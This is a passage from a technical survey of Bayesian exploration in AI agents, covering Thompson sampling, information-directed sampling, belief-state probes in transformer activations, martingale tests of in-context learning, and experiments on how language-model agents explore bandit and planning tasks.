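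The agent's own beliefs, however, imply that leaving is a terrible decision. If the prior is right, the Thompson-sampling agent will eventually walk into the trap, while the Bayes-optimal agent will keep collecting 0.5. The trapped agent still counts as asymptotically optimal, because the standard is the best it could achieve from its present position, which is nothing. Leike and colleagues prove that average regret over time also tends to zero, but only under the extra assumption that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Thompson sampling is therefore a good way to guard against an overly pessimistic prior if mistakes are reversible, but the risk of irreversible mistakes makes it dangerous.

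### Informative actions that are never best

Thompson sampling takes an action only if it is best under some hypothesis, so it never takes an action the agent knows to be suboptimal, however much the agent could learn from it. *From Predictions to Decisions* mentions the extreme case of an action that reveals everything about the environment but earns no reward.

Suppose one of 100 boxes pays 1 each time the agent opens it, and the others pay nothing. The agent can instead use a round to ask which box pays, but it earns nothing that round. Under every hypothesis, the best action is to open the paying box, so an agent using Thompson sampling never asks. It opens boxes in random order and opens an average of 49.5 empty ones before it finds the right one, while an agent that asks first loses only one round.

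Russo and Van Roy addressed this problem in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014). Their method compares the reward the agent expects to give up in the current round with the information it expects to gain about which action is best. For each action, or random mixture of actions, the agent calculates

(expected regret in this round)² / (expected information gain about the best action)

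and chooses whichever has the lowest ratio. For the 100 boxes, the calculation is as follows:

| Action | Expected regret | Information gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask which box pays | 1 | 6.64 bits | 0.15 |
| Open any one box | 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 12.1 |

Asking gives up 0.01 more reward in the current round but provides about 80 times as much information. No mixture of the two has a lower ratio than asking, so the agent asks, then opens the box that gives the reward in every later round.

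The agent counts only information about which action is best. If the boxes also had different serial numbers inside, learning them would not count unless they helped identify the box with the reward. This keeps the agent from seeking information that can't affect its decision. Calculating the information gain requires the joint distribution of the next outcome and the best action, so the one-step predictive isn't enough.

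Russo and Van Roy prove that their method satisfies the same general upper bound on regret as Thompson sampling, √(½KT log K), and in problems like this one it does far better. But the calculation is harder, because the agent has to estimate how every possible outcome of every action would change its beliefs about the best action, rather than just draw one hypothesis.

Information-directed sampling also does not account for the number of rounds left. In the last round, the agent should open a box and take its 1 per cent chance of a reward. But if it hasn't asked yet, it will ask instead, because the ratio is the same with one round left as with a million.

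## What networks trained on prediction retain

Developers train most large networks only to forecast the next item in a sequence. They score each forecast by log loss, under which the best output is the one-step predictive. If such a network retained only its current forecast, it could value an experiment no better than a gambler who remembered only 0.45 for the green box.

Before a network outputs a forecast, it computes hundreds or thousands of other numbers, called activations, which can hold information that the forecast leaves out. Some researchers look for that information by reading the activations. Others feed outcomes sampled from the network's own forecasts back into it and check whether the later forecasts are consistent with one another, as a Bayesian agent's would be.

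### One forecast, three beliefs

Suppose a machine prints a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats this cycle forever. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point doesn't know which part of the cycle comes next.

| Printed so far | What could come next | Chance that the next bit is 1 | Chance that the bit after it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random bit, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 |
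| 1, 0 | The fixed 0 or the fixed 1, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0, 1 | The random bit | 0.5 | 0 |

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) use a hidden Markov model to show that different beliefs can lead to the same forecast of the next token. The model moves at random among hidden states and emits a token, here a bit, with each move. An observer's belief state is the set of probabilities that the model is currently in each hidden state.

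An observer that kept only the forecast of 0.5 couldn't forecast the second bit correctly. *From Predictions to Decisions* proved that a good forecaster with limited memory must retain distinctions that affect later forecasts, but its theorem doesn't cover transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer can access all the earlier tokens before each forecast, so it could discard a distinction and recompute it later. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

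### Reading beliefs from small transformers

Shai and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models with three to five hidden states. These processes are simple enough that the researchers could calculate the exact belief state after every possible input. They then used linear regression to predict the belief state from the network's activations on each input. A linear regression only takes weighted sums, so it can't do much of the Bayesian updating itself.

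Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states. Its belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. The regression recovered this fractal from the last layer's activations. The fractal appeared gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression placed every input near the centre of the triangle, so it couldn't produce the fractal from unrelated activations.

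In Mess3, the distances between belief states closely match the distances between their next-token forecasts, so the process doesn't show that a network retains more than its next forecast. The second process, Random–Random–XOR (RRXOR), generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. The first bit doesn't affect the forecast for the second, but it does affect the forecast for the third once the second is known. An observer who doesn't know where each group of three begins can have 36 different belief states, many of which share a next-token forecast.

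Shai and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of belief states that the regression estimated from the network's activations. These distances matched those between the true belief states (R² = 0.95) much more closely than those between the next-token forecasts (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept many distinctions that did not affect its next output.

Shai and colleagues could not recover these belief states by regression from any single layer, only from the activations of all the layers together. By the last layer, the network could drop any distinction that didn't affect the next forecast. A user who sees only the output, or a researcher who studies only the last layer, would therefore miss most of what the network had computed.

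Combining the layers also gives the regression more inputs, which makes a good fit easier to achieve. But the fit improved as the network's forecasts improved during training, which suggests that the network learned the belief states along with the task. Keenan Pepper found the same belief states in 2024 in a different kind of small network, a recurrent one, which has to carry a memory forward.

A transformer doesn't have to store beliefs in a form that linear regression can read. Rick Goldstein chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved RRXOR perfectly without a linear representation of the belief states. The linear pattern therefore reflects what training tends to produce. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they found beliefs in the activations but did not test whether the network uses them to perform Bayesian updates.

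### How the updating works

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues studied how a transformer updates its beliefs. Bayes' rule works through observations in order, and each update depends on the belief before it. A transformer's attention mechanism, which brings in information from earlier tokens, processes those tokens all at once and adds up their contributions. They found that in a transformer trained on Mess3, attention starts from the belief the network would have with no data and adds a separate correction for each earlier token.

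The drawer of fair and biased coins shows why this sum is only approximate. One head raises the probability of the biased coin from 0.5 to 0.6. Adding 0.1 for each of two heads gives 0.70, close to the correct 0.69. But adding 0.1 for each of six heads gives 1.1, which is too large to be a probability. Bayes' rule gives 0.92. In the trained network, the activations just after attention formed a different fractal from that of the true belief states, and Piotrowski and colleagues could predict its shape from the additive formula. The next part of the layer corrected the pattern, so the final activations matched the true beliefs.

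A network can also keep separate beliefs about the parts of a process instead of one joint belief, which can lose information that matters for decisions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five hidden processes running side by side, each with three hidden states. At each step the network received one combined token, with nothing to indicate that it had five parts. A full joint belief about the five processes takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers. If the processes stay independent given the tokens, five separate beliefs of two numbers each contain the same information. The trained network's activations varied almost entirely along 11 dimensions, close to the 10 that separate beliefs require, even when the network had room for all 242.

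The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. Evidence that a token was random is a reason to discount it for all five processes, so the correct beliefs about the processes now depend on one another. The networks still learned the separate beliefs first, although this made their forecasts worse. With a lot of noise, they later captured some of the dependence, but with a little noise they kept the separate beliefs throughout training. A network that ignores such dependence can forecast almost perfectly and still misjudge a decision where the dependence matters, as the film service did when it treated a user's reactions to two films as independent.

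*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the work to two processes that influence each other. A linear regression on the last layer recovered the beliefs about both with an R² of at least 0.992. These studies strengthen the original finding, but not all of them repeat its most important part, that networks keep more than they need to predict the next token. In the experiments with five processes, each belief corresponds to exactly one forecast for that process's part of the next token, so the network would need the beliefs for next-token prediction alone. RRXOR remains the clearest evidence that networks keep more than that.

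### From toy sequences to text

Nobody can write down the hidden states of English, so nobody can calculate the exact belief state for ordinary text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) avoided this problem by adding a hidden variable to text that a language model wrote. At each token, Jerpelea nudged the model's activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens before switching to one of its two neighbours. He then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on about 100 million tokens of this text, and tried to read from its activations the belief of an ideal observer who knew the whole set-up.

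| Training text | R² with the ideal belief | Correct guesses of the active direction |
|---|---|---|
| Directions move around the ring | 0.49 | 58% |
| Directions jump to any of the other seven | 0.41 | 52% |

The ideal observer guessed correctly 76 per cent of the time. A model trained on text with no nudging had a low R². The gap between the two rows is only 0.08, so most of the match came from recognising the active direction from recent words, which both models could learn to do. The two models did equally well on the part of each document before the first change of direction, where knowing the ring doesn't help, so the gap probably reflects what the first model had learned about the transitions.

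Jerpelea supports this with a second test, which averaged the activations for each direction, again using only text before the first change, and checked whether the averages formed a ring. Of the 2,520 ways to order eight items on a ring, the true order fitted the first model best, but it ranked near the middle in the two comparison models. The first model had therefore learned which directions were likely to follow which, information that matters more for predicting later tokens than the next one.

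Evidence from language models trained on real text is weaker still. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the activations of Google's open model Gemma-2-9B for the triangles and higher-dimensional shapes that beliefs about a few hidden states would form. Levinson found 13 candidates but calls the evidence preliminary. Unrelated features can happen to fill the same shape, even when position within it adds no predictive information beyond the individual features.

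### Agents trained by reward

Training a network to act favors retaining a belief more directly than training it to predict does. In a bandit problem, an agent that has seen one success and one failure from an arm should often explore that arm when an agent that has seen 100 of each shouldn't, although both forecast a 0.5 chance of success. A network trained for reward over many such problems loses reward if it treats the two cases the same.

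In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues trained recurrent networks on families of prediction and bandit tasks with known Bayes-optimal solutions. The networks behaved almost like the Bayes-optimal agents, but similar behaviour alone wouldn't show that they kept similar information. The researchers therefore looked for a mapping between the internal states of the two systems in which matched states produced matching outputs and still matched after the next observation. They found that one system could approximately simulate the other in this way.

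This is stronger evidence than a regression at a single moment because it also covers how the state changes as data arrive. The evidence applies to tasks from the same family as the training tasks. The later paper *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* found that networks trained on log loss, including transformers, could closely match Bayes-optimal forecasters on sequences whose source changes without warning. The variBAD experiments also showed a learned belief narrowing as an agent searched a grid, but the designers had built a component for the belief into the network.

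### The martingale test

Internet text does not come from a well-defined family of tasks with a known prior. But if the forecasts of a language model trained on it come from a posterior, its current forecast must still equal the average of its possible later forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, as in the farmer's soil test. A sequence of forecasts with this property is a martingale.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, explain why this matters with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. Someone might ask a language model to simulate the other 50 results many times to decide whether the trial is worth finishing. The order of the patients is arbitrary, so the model's average forecast should be the same for patient 51 as for patient 100. The forecast should not drift as the model simulates more patients, because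 the simulated results are not new data.

They tested six language models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-4. In the simplest experiment, they gave a model 50 results from a biased coin, had it generate 25 or 100 more, and repeated this many times. They then checked two consequences of the martingale property:

1. The average outcome should be the same early and late in the generated sequences.
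2. An imagined outcome should be equally correlated with the one right after it and with those further ahead.

They compared the results with the range that a Bayesian model with a uniform prior would produce by chance. With 25 imagined tosses, most models stayed within that range, and GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100 tosses, more models fell outside it. When the data came from a normal distribution instead of a coin, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a version written in words, about patients with a symptom and a disease.

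A third check measured how much the average of the imagined tosses varied between runs. This spread estimates the model's epistemic uncertainty, and it should shrink at a known rate as the model is given more real tosses. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had little data. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian rate.

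Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning, what a language model picks up from examples in its prompt, is not Bayesian. Their tests rule out an exact match with Bayesian inference, but a fairly small flaw can make a model fail them. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of a slip at each step, such as switching to a different kind of text, it has a 63 per cent chance of at least one slip in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues raise this problem, and they used short sequences and removed outliers to reduce it.

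A model can also pass the first two checks without having learned anything. If it forecasts 0.5 for every toss, whatever it has seen, its forecasts never drift. The first two checks test whether forecasts are consistent, and only the third tests whether they reflect how much the model still has to learn. Failing any of the three is a practical problem for Thompson sampling that simulates future outcomes, because the averages of those outcomes are then not draws from a posterior.

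*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that current language models aren't exactly Bayesian. One reason is that a transformer reads its examples in order, so shuffling them can change the forecast even when the order carries no information. The paper proposes measuring how far a model departs from exact Bayesian prediction as extra code length, or equivalently extra log loss, instead of grading it pass or fail.

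In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved the test to multiple-choice questions, where they could calculate the model's probability for each answer exactly. They had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, answer the same question repeatedly, with all the earlier answers visible to the model. In their main example, the average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with a few answers that the model had given independently reduced the drift, as did extra training that penalised differences between the model's early and later forecasts.

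A model's forecasts can settle down and still be poor. On a test of common-sense questions, Llama answered 78 per cent correctly when asked once, but only 50 per cent when Kim and colleagues used its long-run answers from a list it generated unaided. Starting the list with five independent answers brought accuracy back to 78 per cent. The model may settle partly because it copies its own recent answers. Kim and colleagues also note that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian forecasting, and in their experiments less drift did not always mean better-calibrated probabilities.

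### Why one outcome can't reward an honest posterior

The information is hard to read from activations and unreliable in imagined sequences. Some methods instead train the network to output its posterior. For each input, the network outputs a distribution over possible forecasts, and training scores that distribution against the one outcome that occurred. Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman proved in 2022 and 2023 that in many of these methods, the score doesn't favor distributions that accurately represent the network's uncertainty.

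The basic reason takes only one line. Let Q be the reported distribution over hypotheses and S(Q, y) its penalty when the outcome is y. The expected penalty is

Σ_θ p(θ|D) Σ_y p(y|θ) S(Q, y) = Σ_y p(y|D) S(Q, y)

The single-bet result applies here, with the report as the bet. The right side contains the one-step predictive but not the posterior, so any report that is best for an agent with the fair coin is also best for an agent with the trick coin. Therefore, no choice of S can make an honest report the only best one for both agents.

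Two common kinds of penalty fail in different ways. One averages the reported hypotheses into a forecast and takes its log loss. The other takes the log loss of each hypothesis and then averages the losses. The table gives the expected penalty for either coin:

| Reported belief about the chance of heads | Log loss of the average | Average of the log losses |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
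| Any value from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.69 | Infinite |

The first penalty is the same for all three reports, so training does not favour any of them. The second penalty favours reporting 0.5 with certainty, even when the agent holds the trick coin and the last report is the honest one.

This is compatible with Shai and colleagues' findings on RRXOR. Their networks predicted a whole sequence, so information about the hidden state reduced the loss on later tokens. A network trained on one label per image makes no later predictions that such information could improve.

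### Training on pairs

A joint prediction of two outcomes of the same kind is enough to reveal some of the posterior. An agent with the fair coin assigns a probability of 0.25 to two heads in a row, while an agent with the trick coin assigns 0.5. Scoring the agents on both tosses together can therefore distinguish them.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a training method. For each question, the researchers collect two independent answers and train a network to predict both, showing it the first answer before it predicts the second. They compare this to a student who peeks at a classmate's paper. A student who already knows how experts answer gains nothing by peeking, so the amount that seeing the first answer changes the network's prediction of the second measures the network's ignorance.

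For an answer y, their measure is

p(y) × [p(y again | y) − p(y)]

For heads, the measure is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 with the fair coin and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 with the trick coin. These are the epistemic variances of the two coins. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the network's forecasts for pairs are calibrated, meaning they match the observed frequencies, the measure equals the average squared gap between the network's forecast and the true probability. For example, if the measure is 0.0005 for a group of coins that the network forecasts at 0.5, at least 95 per cent of those coins must have a true chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6.

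The guarantee doesn't require a correct prior or a network flexible enough to fit the data. Ensembles lack this guarantee because their members can all agree on a wrong prediction.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small photographs that more than 50 people had each labelled. The network had to predict what share of people would choose each label. A blurred photograph can divide the labellers, and the network should be able to distinguish that disagreement from its own ignorance. In a harder version, they added more categories and scrambled the middle of each picture. The table compares the squared error that each method predicted for itself with its actual squared error, summed over the labels:

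| Method | Predicted error | Actual error | Predicted error, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on pairs, best version | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Distribution over forecasts, scored on single labels | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled in the harder version, but its predicted error didn't change. The network trained on pairs predicted its own error well in both versions and was as accurate as the ensemble on the original photographs. The epinet did well on the Neural Testbed but underestimated its error here. These results are compatible because the Testbed scored predictions for several inputs together, while the test on photographs measures how far each forecast is from the truth.

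The method also works when the answers are sentences. Johnson and colleagues trained a small transformer to make true statements about the digits of π, such as whether a given digit is even. Suppose one statement in five names the digit, and the network assigns equal probability to all ten digits. It then gives "It is 7" a probability of 0.02, which rises to 0.2 if that sentence is supplied as the first answer. The ratio of the two is 0.1, and for a calibrated network the chance that the statement is false is at most one minus that ratio, or 0.9. False statements were usually a little less frequent than this limit. The exceptions included malformed sentences, for which the ratio was sometimes enormous and therefore meaningless.

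Training on pairs needs two independent answers to the same question, which most collections of text and images don't contain. It also recovers only the mean and variance of the network's beliefs about each question. Suppose there is a 0.40 chance that a new gambling box always pays and a 0.60 chance that it pays 8 per cent of the time. The probability of each pair of results is within 0.003 of the green box's, so a network trained on pairs could hardly distinguish the two boxes. But after one failure, a player with 100 coins should try the green box again and stop playing the new one, because the failure shows that it pays only 8 per cent of the time.

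## Whether language-model agents explore

A network can retain more information than its next forecast contains and still not use it when choosing. To explore well, an agent must hold the relevant uncertainty, work out what an observation would be worth, and act on the answer. A gambler might remember that there are two kinds of green box but never calculate that the first coin is worth inserting, or might do the calculation and keep the coin anyway. Experiments suggest that language models can fail in both ways.

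As of 2026, how well language models explore depends on the test. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) found that two of three models did as well as a standard algorithm on a small bandit problem when the options had meaningless names, but that some misleading names made all three do worse. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) found that several models were at least as good as people at drawing conclusions from evidence, but worse at choosing which evidence to collect. Older models failed more severely, and experiments on them help show which ability they lacked.

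### GPT-4 and the five buttons

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that several later studies reuse. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each played a bandit problem described in the prompt, choosing one of five buttons in each of 100 rounds. One button gave a reward 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. Each prompt included the results of earlier rounds.

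The experiment used 32 prompt designs, which combined two versions of each of five features. The options were either buttons or advertisements. The prompt either hinted at the need to explore or didn't, and it either listed every past round or gave the number of plays and average reward for each option. The model either answered at once or reasoned step by step first, and it gave either a single choice or a probability for each option.

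Rewards over 100 rounds are too noisy to separate good methods from bad ones. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore counted the runs in which the model never chose the best button in the second half of the run, a sign that it was stuck on a worse one. The table compares four GPT-4 set-ups with three algorithms. One of the algorithms, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to each button's average reward and chooses the button with the highest total. The bonus is larger for buttons it has tried less.

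| Agent | Runs that never chose the best button in the second half | Rounds spent on the button with the highest average so far | Rounds spent on the least-played button |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 52% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4, summarised history | 60% | 99% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4, probabilities for each button | 0% | 45% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4, summary, hint and reasoning | 0% | 69% | 6.6% |
| Greedy algorithm | 48% | 100% | 1.0% |
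| Thompson sampling | 1% | 62% | 5.6% |
| UCB | 2% | 76% | 3.6% |

GPT-4 explored reliably only when the prompt included a summary, a hint and a request to reason, with a reminder to reason at the end. Without the reminder, three runs in ten failed. When GPT-4 gave probabilities, it avoided getting stuck but kept spreading its choices over all five buttons instead of settling on the best one. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4.

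The summarised history gave GPT-4, in effect, the counts of successes and failures that an agent needs to compute its posterior. GPT-4 still chose the button with the highest average in 99 per cent of rounds, so supplying information about the uncertainty was not enough to make it explore.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also argue that the summary was necessary. In a longer, 200-round test, they compared the successful prompt with a version that listed the raw history. About one run in 40 failed with the summary and about five in 40 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The GPT-4 figures in the table come from only ten runs each, and the model dates from June 2023.

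### Calculating the right choice and not taking it

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model acts on its own calculations. They asked the largest version of Google's open model Gemma 2, which has 27 billion parameters, to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each button's score and choose accordingly. The model's calculations identified the right button in 87 per cent of cases. But it chose the best-scoring button overall only 21 per cent of the time, while it chose the best-scoring button among those it had already tried 58 per cent of the time.

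UCB gives untried buttons the highest priority, so Gemma was mostly failing to try something new just after calculating that it should. Although the UCB score isn't a full value-of-information calculation, it also gives extra weight to options the agent knows little about.

With ten buttons and 50 rounds, the 27-billion-parameter model tried 65 per cent of the buttons on average when it reasoned step by step, and the smallest version, with 2 billion parameters, tried 40 per cent. Without reasoning, all the versions tried about 25 per cent. They tried few new buttons after the first ten rounds. The smallest model also copied its history. When Schmied and colleagues gave it histories in which one button appeared many times, it chose that button up to 96 per cent of the time, even if the reward was low. The largest model did so only 14 per cent of the time, but it was greedy instead.

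Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller models on their own reasoning, strengthening the reasoning that led to higher rewards. This lowered regret and made the smallest model try more buttons. When the history contained few repeats, it chose the most frequent button 35 per cent of the time, down from 70 per cent before training. Adding a bonus of 1 during training for choosing an untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50 to 70 per cent. Training a model to imitate games played by UCB brought its regret close to UCB's.

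The simplest remedy, making the agent try every button once at the start, helped most. With it, the largest model did almost as well as UCB without any extra training, so it could evidently use information once it had it. But an agent that tries everything once does so without weighing what it would learn, so it would put a coin in the brown gambling box as readily as in the green one.

### Tests with newer models

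Austin and colleagues gave three models a choice between options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. The table shows results from a version without noise, in which trying an option once revealed its reward. Regret is 0 for an agent that always picks the best option and 1 for an agent that always picks the worst. The rank names were "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". In the last column, the option called "Highest" had the lowest reward.

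| Agent | Random strings as names | Accurate rank names | Swapped rank names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random names, Gemini and Qwen matched UCB. This is easy to do without noise, because a greedy agent makes no further mistakes once it has tried all three options. None of the three models was among the strongest available in 2026, so the strongest models may do better.

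Austin and colleagues treat any influence of the names as a departure from correct behaviour, which is too strict if the agent is Bayesian. An agent that trusts the names and gets 25 from "Highest" should expect less from the other two options and keep choosing "Highest". It then never collects the evidence that the names are wrong, like AIXI under the prior that kept it on a fixed policy. The models' high regret could therefore come from trusting the names too much, even if they valued information correctly given that trust.

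The researchers also shifted the average rewards to −25, −50 and −75 without changing the gaps between the options, and the models explored much more. The shift should make no difference to an agent with no expectations about the scale of rewards. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models had learned such expectations from their training text, in which positive rewards usually mean success.

Guiomar and colleagues separated collecting evidence from using it. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90 per cent of the time and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked in each round, and then names the one that favours red. Only the final answer counts, so a press is valuable only for the information it provides.

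To measure how well each player collected evidence, the researchers calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have given the right answer from the same presses. They compared that with the success rate of an optimal player, 67.8 per cent. The rest of the player's shortfall came from drawing the wrong conclusion. The table gives both losses in percentage points:

| Player | Lost by collecting poor evidence | Lost by drawing poor conclusions |
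|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 | 2.9 |

In eight models tested with and without extended reasoning, it reduced the loss from poor conclusions by 10.9 points but the loss from poor evidence by only 3.0. Every model was worse than the human players at collecting evidence. Too little reasoning doesn't easily explain the gap, since OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b wrote more reasoning before each press than before its final answer.

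The best strategy here is to press the button most likely to favour red. If one button has probability 1/2 and each of the others 1/6, pressing the most likely one provides about 0.15 bits of information about which button is biased, and pressing another provides about 0.08. Models that could identify the most likely button at the end often failed to press it earlier. They had computed, or could compute, the relevant probabilities, but didn't use them to choose informative presses. This mistake differs from the greedy choices of GPT-4 and Gemma, because always pressing the most likely button is optimal here.

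### Is the uncertainty absent or unused?

An agent that never tries an unfamiliar option may have no record of how little it knows about that option, or it may have one that doesn't affect its choices. Its choices can look the same in both cases, so researchers need other observations to tell them apart.

Researchers can supply the missing information and see whether the agent starts to explore. GPT-4 remained greedy when it had the counts, which suggests that the problem was not simply missing information. However, it might have read the counts without working out what they implied about its uncertainty. Gemma's case is clearer because the model itself wrote scores that favoured an untried button.

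A more direct test would be to ask a model for conditional forecasts. One more success should raise the forecast much more for an option with one success and one failure than for an option with 100 of each. A model that gives the same answer for both lacks the uncertainty it needs to decide what to explore. If it answers correctly but values a trial of either option equally with many rounds left, it has that uncertainty but isn't using it.

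Researchers can also compare a model's activations with its actions. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, did this with gpt-oss-20b in a small maze where the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated the model's belief about its situation from its activations and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. They then split the expected loss from each action into the value of knowing the true position before choosing and the belief–action gap, which is the loss from not taking the best action given the belief.

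The belief–action gap made up 0.467 of a total loss of 0.681 before the model reasoned, and 0.268 of 0.582 afterward. The position also became harder to read from the activations, so reasoning had brought the action closer to the belief without making the belief sharper. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path but still walked into it.

The exact figures should be treated with caution, because the inferred values predicted only 29 per cent of the model's choices before reasoning and 45 per cent after it, with four directions to choose from. The whole maze was also visible in the prompt, so the model had nothing to explore. The experiment shows that a model can have a belief without acting on it, but it does not show that this is why models explore too little.

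*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) looked for the cause in a game where players combine elements to discover new ones. In Llama 3.1 70B, the activations represented both the model's uncertainty about an element and the element's "empowerment", which reflects how many further discoveries it could lead to. Uncertainty appeared in the early layers, where the activations also best predicted the model's choice. Empowerment appeared only in later layers and had little apparent influence on the choice. The paper suggests that the model may choose before it has processed empowerment. If so, this model used its uncertainty but neglected what a discovery would make possible later.

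These results are correlational. To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the model's choice changes. Editing the activations gave Okcu and colleagues little control over the model's action. When they gave the model reasoning text copied from a different decision, its choice tended to follow the text. This is a practical reason to have models write down their uncertainty.

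### Posterior sampling in words

*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) divides posterior sampling among three calls to a language model. In one, the model writes down what the agent has learned and how uncertain it still is, and it revises this written posterior after each episode. In another, it samples a hypothesis from the posterior, and in the third it chooses actions based on that hypothesis. None of the prompts tells the model to explore.

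On the same five-button problem that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, GPT-4o kept accurate counts after the researchers told it the prior was Beta(1,1). But when it had to draw a random hypothesis at ordinary settings, it often proposed one that favoured the button with the most successes, which made the agent nearly greedy. At a higher temperature, which makes the model's output more random, the agent had lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling over 100 rounds. Arumugam and Griffiths expect that at lower temperatures, regret would eventually grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

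For other tasks, they compared the method with agents that had to work out a strategy from a record of earlier attempts. One task was a river with three positions, where swimming downstream earns 0.005 and reaching the far end upstream earns 1. Each stroke upstream succeeds 35 per cent of the time. An agent that saw all its past attempts settled for the small reward in 60 per cent of trials. The posterior-sampling agent also failed with GPT-4o, which couldn't keep the long written posterior up to date. With o1-mini, a model trained to reason, the agent did as well as conventional posterior sampling, but its planning failed on a longer river.

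Posterior sampling also beat the other agents at finding a three-digit code in eight attempts and at Wordle, a word-guessing game. In Wordle, the best of the other agents did not do significantly better with the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 than posterior sampling did with GPT-4o, which suggests that the procedure made up for a weaker model. However, the researchers supplied a suitable prior for each task, and finding one is part of exploring.

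In a customer-service task, an agent had 20 turns to ask questions or suggest fixes. When GPT-4o wrote its own list of possible faults, it sometimes omitted the real one, and the method had no way to recover. When the researchers made sure the list included the real fault and let GPT-4o choose its probability, the agent did far better than the others.

In other designs, the model supplies probabilities and a program decides what to do with them. BED-LLM chooses questions this way. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the agent weighs the expected gain from asking a user a question against the burden of interrupting them. In four domains, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules for when to ask. *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024) added Thompson sampling to a language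 model retrained to predict rewards, which did much better than always choosing the action with the highest predicted reward.

### What bandit tasks leave out

In a bandit problem, the agent has a complete list of options, its choices don't change what it can do later, and a short table of counts contains everything it needs to remember. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that such summaries stop helping when the agent has many options or faces many situations, since it may try each one only a few times. In most practical tasks, the agent must also think of the hypotheses itself, which the customer-service agent failed to do.

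*Failing to Explore* (2026) tested models on a wider range of interactive tasks and found that simple explore-then-exploit programs beat them on every task at every budget. In one task, the agent searches for the highest point of a hidden function. Qwen2.5-7B, a small and already old model, often found a minor peak early and spent most of its remaining attempts near it. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) studies navigation and web tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings and must carry information from one step to the next.

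Bandits also make it hard to judge a single choice, because every play both earns a reward and provides information. An agent that picks an unpromising option may be exploring or may have made a mistake. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids this with a planning task, Ask2Decide, in which a person knows facts that the agent can learn only by asking. A solver calculates how much each missing fact could change the best plan, so researchers can compare the questions an agent asks with those worth asking. The task also includes missing facts that don't affect the best plan. An agent that asks about these as often as the others is seeking information without working out its value.

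## Whether a capable agent must keep its hypotheses distinguishable

Language models that explore badly don't show what an agent needs in order to explore well. One argument says that it must keep its hypotheses distinguishable:

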